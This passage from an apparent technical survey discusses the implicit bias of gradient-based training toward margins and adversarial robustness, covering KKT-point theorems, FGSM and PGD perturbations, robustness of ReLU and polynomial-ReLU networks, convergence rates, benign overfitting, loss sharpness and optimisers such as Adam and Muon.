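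In the two-weight network, an ℓ2 attack of radius 1.5 rules out the direction (0, 1), whose margin is only 1, so gradient flow from any positive starting weights ends along (1, 0). With a radius of 0.5, both directions withstand the attack, and training can still end along the worse one, (0, 1), if b starts far enough above a.

Lyu and Zhu prove the adversarial counterpart of the KKT theorem in *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. For homogeneous networks under gradient flow, the limit direction of the weights is a KKT point of a problem that maximises the margin on the adversarial examples. The clean data need not be linearly separable.

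The theorem covers three standard attacks, in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient method (FGM) moves the input along the gradient, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, projecting the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. All three use only the sign or the direction of the input gradient. In a homogeneous network, scaling θ by c changes neither the sign nor the direction, so the perturbation stays the same and the attacked score still scales by c^L.

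The resulting margin is a margin on the examples that the chosen attack finds, which may not be the worst ones. Consider a network with two neurons and one input,

f(x) = [1 + 0.1x]₊ − [10x − 5]₊,

where ₊ again replaces negative values by zero. Suppose a training example with label +1 sits at x = 0 and the attack radius is 1. The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to x = −1, where the score is 0.9. At x = 1 the score is −3.9. PGD fails in the same way if it starts from the example itself, though a random start can avoid the trap. The KKT theorem would treat this example as safe.

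For deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without activations in between, Lyu and Zhu prove the stronger result that gradient descent makes the product of the matrices converge in direction to the maximum-margin classifier of the original, unattacked data. This can hold in general only for ℓ2 attacks. In a network with L layers, the smallest sum of squared weights that produces a given product w is L‖w‖₂^(2/L), so minimising this sum under the attacked constraints gives the shortest w that meets them. That w is the robust SVM, which has the same direction as the ordinary SVM under ℓ2 attacks but can have a different one under ℓ∞ attacks.

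Both results assume step sizes far smaller than those used in practice. The theorem for nonlinear networks assumes infinitely small steps. Feng and Paudice list this paper and Lyu and Zhu's 2025 sequel on a generalised margin among analyses that need steps exponentially small in the dimension. Their own proof allows any constant step size but covers only linear classifiers.

The KKT approach also extends to networks whose layers multiply tensors, for inputs such as images with many spectral channels. *Transformed Low-Rank Parameterization Can Help Robust Generalization for Tensor Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that adversarial training with gradient flow can push the weights of highly over-parameterised ReLU networks of this kind towards approximately low rank. The paper's bound on the gap between robust training and test loss is smaller when the rank is lower, so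 this bias may improve robustness on new data. The argument requires a smooth loss with an exponential-type tail, such as the logistic loss.

### Clean training that misses a robust network

If the training loss includes no attack, gradient flow can end at a non-robust network even when the same architecture contains a robust one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved this in 2022 for two-layer ReLU networks and small ℓ2 attacks. In the settings they study, every KKT point of the clean margin problem is non-robust, so finding a better local optimum of that problem would not make the network robust.

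The mechanism can be seen in the special case of a two-layer ReLU network without biases and n orthogonal inputs of length √d, half from each class. The smallest weights that give every example a score of 1 use one neuron direction for all positive examples and one for all negative examples. Examples share a direction because a neuron that fits m orthogonal examples adds only √m times as much to the total size of the weights as a neuron that fits one.

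The attacker can exploit the sharing. To attack a positive example, add

δ = −(1/n) Σₖ yₖxₖ.

This perturbation, of length √(d/n), moves the input slightly along every training input at once. The small effects add up in the two shared neurons and bring the score from 1 to 0. The negative of the perturbation does the same to every negative example.

With d = 10,000 and n = 400, the inputs have length 100 and an attack of length 5 is enough. A more robust network uses a separate neuron for each example,

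f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ [xᵢ·x/d − 1/2]₊.

This network withstands any attack shorter than 50, because such an attack can neither switch off the example's own neuron nor switch on any other. Allowing biases in the first network would barely change its smallest-norm solution at these sizes. If the adversarial training loss at radius 20 went to zero, training could not end at the shared-neuron solution.

A network can be fragile in this way and still have low error on unperturbed inputs. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) summarises a 2023 result by Frei and colleagues for data in clusters with little correlation between them. On such data, a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow classifies fresh inputs well but fails under attacks of small radius, although one can construct a much more robust network of the same kind. The calculation above suggests why more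 data from the same clusters would not help. If each input becomes the centre of a tight cluster, the number of clusters replaces n, so extra examples do not change the weakness.

### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal restore robustness on clustered data by changing the activation to a polynomial ReLU, which raises the usual ReLU output to a power p. Gradient flow then finds a network that withstands attacks of a fixed size, without training on any adversarial examples.

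The orthogonal inputs give a simple reason why raising the ReLU to a power can help. Let a neuron with weights w output [w·x]₊ᵖ/‖w‖₂^(p−1), where the division ensures that doubling w doubles the output. To produce the same output on each example, a neuron shared by m examples needs m^(p/2) times the weight norm of a neuron for one example, while m separate neurons need m times that norm in total. Sharing needs less total norm for p = 1, both need the same at p = 2, and separate neurons need less for any larger p.

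With p = 3, the network with the smallest parameter norm is f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ[xᵢ·x/d]₊³. In the case with d = 10,000, it withstands every attack shorter than 70.7. This is half the distance between two training inputs, so no classifier could protect both members of a pair with opposite labels against longer attacks. Without the division by ‖w‖₂^(p−1), the shared neuron would have the smaller parameter norm for every p.

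This comparison concerns the smallest-norm solution, whereas Min and Vidal's theorem concerns the training of a shallow network on clustered data. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* also reports experiments on real data in which the changed activation improves robustness. However, this robustness depends on how well the activation matches the data, whereas adversarial training specifies the attack in the loss.

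### Slow convergence in a two-neuron network

Even if gradient flow has a robust limit, gradient descent can be slow to approach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, prove this for clean training of the network

f(x) = [w₁x + b₁]₊ − [w₂x + b₂]₊

on two points, x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The largest distance a boundary can keep from both points is 1, with the boundary at x = 0. Once the average exponential loss is below 1/2, gradient flow converges to the direction (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) of (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂), which puts the boundary there.

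Gradient descent with small steps has the same limit. After a while each neuron responds to only one of the two points, and the boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator converges to (w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂)/2, evaluated at the start of this phase. The denominator grows like log t, so the boundary's distance from the centre shrinks at exactly the rate 1/log t unless the numerator's limit is zero.

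Suppose this phase starts from (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (2, 0, −1, 0.5) with step size 0.1. According to the formulas, the boundary is about 0.06 from the centre after a million steps and 0.03 after 10¹². In this example, the margin is already 94% of the best possible after a million steps, although Smorodinsky and colleagues call the rate prohibitively slow. The slow rate matters most if the starting weights are badly unbalanced or the margin must be very close to the optimum.

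In their simulations, common ways of choosing the initial weights often made convergence even slower. They expect larger networks to have the same problem because a small, slowly converging network can form inside a large one, though the theorem does not prove this. They also warn that the normalised steps that speed up linear training could overshoot in a ReLU network and permanently deactivate some neurons.

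### Benign overfitting in two-layer networks

The benign overfitting results for linear models have a counterpart for networks with one hidden layer. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use the mixture x = yμ + ξ with a small share β of the labels wrong, and train under ℓ2 attacks of radius α. They prove that adversarial training can drive the robust training loss to zero, so the network fits even the wrong labels under attack. The standard error on fresh data is still close to β, and so is the robust error if the attack is small enough.

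The network has m hidden neurons, half with a fixed output weight of +1 and half with −1, and training changes only the first layer. The activation can be a ReLU, a leaky ReLU or a smoothed leaky ReLU. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

- a dimension d of at least n², n²α² and n‖μ‖₂²
- an attack radius α no larger than ‖μ‖₂
- a step size of at most 1/d², and initial weights whose total length is no greater than the step size
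- at least log m training examples.

The over-parameterisation comes from the input dimension. The width m can be small, or it can be exponentially large in n.

The initial weights are paired so that the output is exactly zero, which gives every training example the same influence on the first step. That step moves each neuron along a sum of the vectors yᵢxᵢ, weighted by the slope of the activation, and is larger than the tiny initial weights. Training therefore begins close to the average of these vectors, the direction that also did well for linear classifiers when the noise was large.

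These conditions are even further from practice than those for linear classifiers. Ignoring constants, the theorem requires about a million dimensions and a step size of at most about 10⁻¹² for 1,000 examples. The training algorithm also finds the exact worst perturbation at every step after the first, which is generally impractical for a network.

At α = ‖μ‖₂, no classifier can be reliably robust on new inputs, as in the earlier example of two Gaussian classes. The theorem still guarantees that the network fits all the attacked training examples.

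Wang and colleagues question the earlier linear result of Chen and colleagues because it does not show that the trained classifier has a small robust training error. Chen and colleagues assume an attack radius below the margin, so the convergence theorems for linear classifiers provide the missing guarantee for the attacks those theorems cover.

### Loss curvature during adversarial training

Theories of gradient flow leave out the step size, but practical training uses large steps. Whether these steps are stable depends on the curvature of the loss. Along a direction with constant curvature h, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by |1 − ηh|, so the distance grows if h exceeds 2/η. Sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives.

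Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in clean full-batch training, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there, a pattern known as the edge of stability. In adversarial training, by contrast, Feng and Paudice find that sharpness rises at first, then oscillates with a downward trend and ends well below 2/η. The adversarial loss begins to oscillate around the same time but keeps falling over longer periods.

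They trained four kinds of network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes.

| Network | Structure | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | two hidden layers of 256 neurons | 854,000 |
| Convolutional | two convolutional layers and one hidden layer of 128 neurons | 544,000 |
| ResNet | nine residual blocks | 293,000 |
| Vision transformer | four layers with eight attention heads each | 661,000 |

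Training used squared loss and the full dataset at every step. The pattern appeared with both FGSM and PGD, at ℓ∞ radii of 2/255 to 4/255 and ℓ2 radii of 28/255 to 112/255. These radii are smaller than the usual 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 127/255 for ℓ2 because the aim was to study the curvature, not to obtain the most robust network. The pattern also appeared for the last three networks on SVHN, and with 600 or 800 training images.

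Feng and Paudice tested whether the decline in sharpness comes from the attack itself or only from the fact that adversarial examples change at every step. When they trained the convolutional network with small random perturbations instead of the attack, sharpness behaved as in clean training, which suggests that the attack causes the decline.

They also prove this difference in sharpness for a two-parameter model, f(z) = y(x + z), which must output 0 at the input z = 0. The loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With no attack, any point with x = 0 or y = 0 is optimal, and gradient descent from suitable starting points ends with sharpness close to 2/η. An attack of radius c shifts the input, so the loss can be zero only if the slope y is zero. Training then ends with sharpness of order η + c². For η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the sharpness is about 200 without the attack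 and, up to a constant factor, 0.02 with it.

A serious limitation of this model is that its target is zero. The attack removes all dependence on the input, which is harmless in this case but would make a real classifier useless. The evidence for networks is therefore mainly experimental and comes from small datasets.

The experiments also fall outside the KKT theory, because their networks use smooth activations that are not homogeneous and the squared loss does not send the weights to infinity. The squared loss makes it easier to isolate the effect of the attack. With the logistic loss, curvature can fall even in clean training, because the second derivative of the loss vanishes as the scores grow.

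### Other optimisers

The results on other optimisers for homogeneous networks concern clean training. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extends the KKT theorem from gradient flow to steepest descent with infinitely small steps in any norm. Once the network classifies the whole training set correctly, a margin measured in the optimiser's norm starts to increase, and every limit direction of the weights is a KKT point of the margin-maximisation problem in that norm.

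*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies two optimisers used in practice. Muon replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a nearby matrix whose singular values are all about equal, so it approximates steepest descent in the spectral norm. Adam resembles sign descent, which is steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm. For networks with smooth activations, the limits of both optimisers are again KKT points of a margin problem and may not have the largest margin.

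*The Implicit Bias for Adaptive Optimization Algorithms on Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020) proves that Adam and the related method RMSProp reach KKT points of the ℓ2 margin problem, which appears to contradict the newer result. The stability constant in Adam's denominator can explain the difference, as it does for linear classifiers.

AdaGrad, another adaptive optimiser, does not generally reach an ℓ2 KKT point. It divides each gradient coordinate by the square root of the sum of that coordinate's squared gradients so far, so early gradients permanently affect the relative step sizes.

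Depth also narrows the range of schedules for which Adam behaves like sign descent. For a network of degree L, *Watch Your Step* treats learning rates that decay more slowly than t^(1/L − 1) as a separate case. With three layers this boundary is t^(−2/3), so a rate proportional to 1/√t falls in the separate case. The analysis assumes that the loss goes to zero, the direction of the weights converges and the limit classifies every example with a positive margin.

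These norms measure the weights of the whole network, so they do not indicate which attack the network will resist. In a linear classifier, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is the score lost per unit of ℓ∞ attack, but in a deep network the norm of θ has no such direct relation to an attack on the input.

### Networks that are not homogeneous

Residual networks and networks with biases in later layers are not exactly homogeneous in their weights, but their highest-degree part dominates once the weights are large. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) uses this to extend the KKT result to clean training with gradient descent and the exponential loss. The limit direction of the weights is a KKT point of the margin problem for the highest-degree part alone.

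The highest-degree part can take a long time to dominate. Two residual layers with one weight each compute (1 + a)(1 + b)x, whose highest-degree part is abx. With x = 1 and a = b, a score of 10 gives an exponential loss of 0.000045, but a is then about 2.16 and the highest-degree part supplies only 47% of the score. For it to supply 90%, the score would have to be about 380 and the loss about 10⁻¹⁶⁵. At any loss reached in practice, the terms that the limit theorem discards can still affect the classifier substantially.
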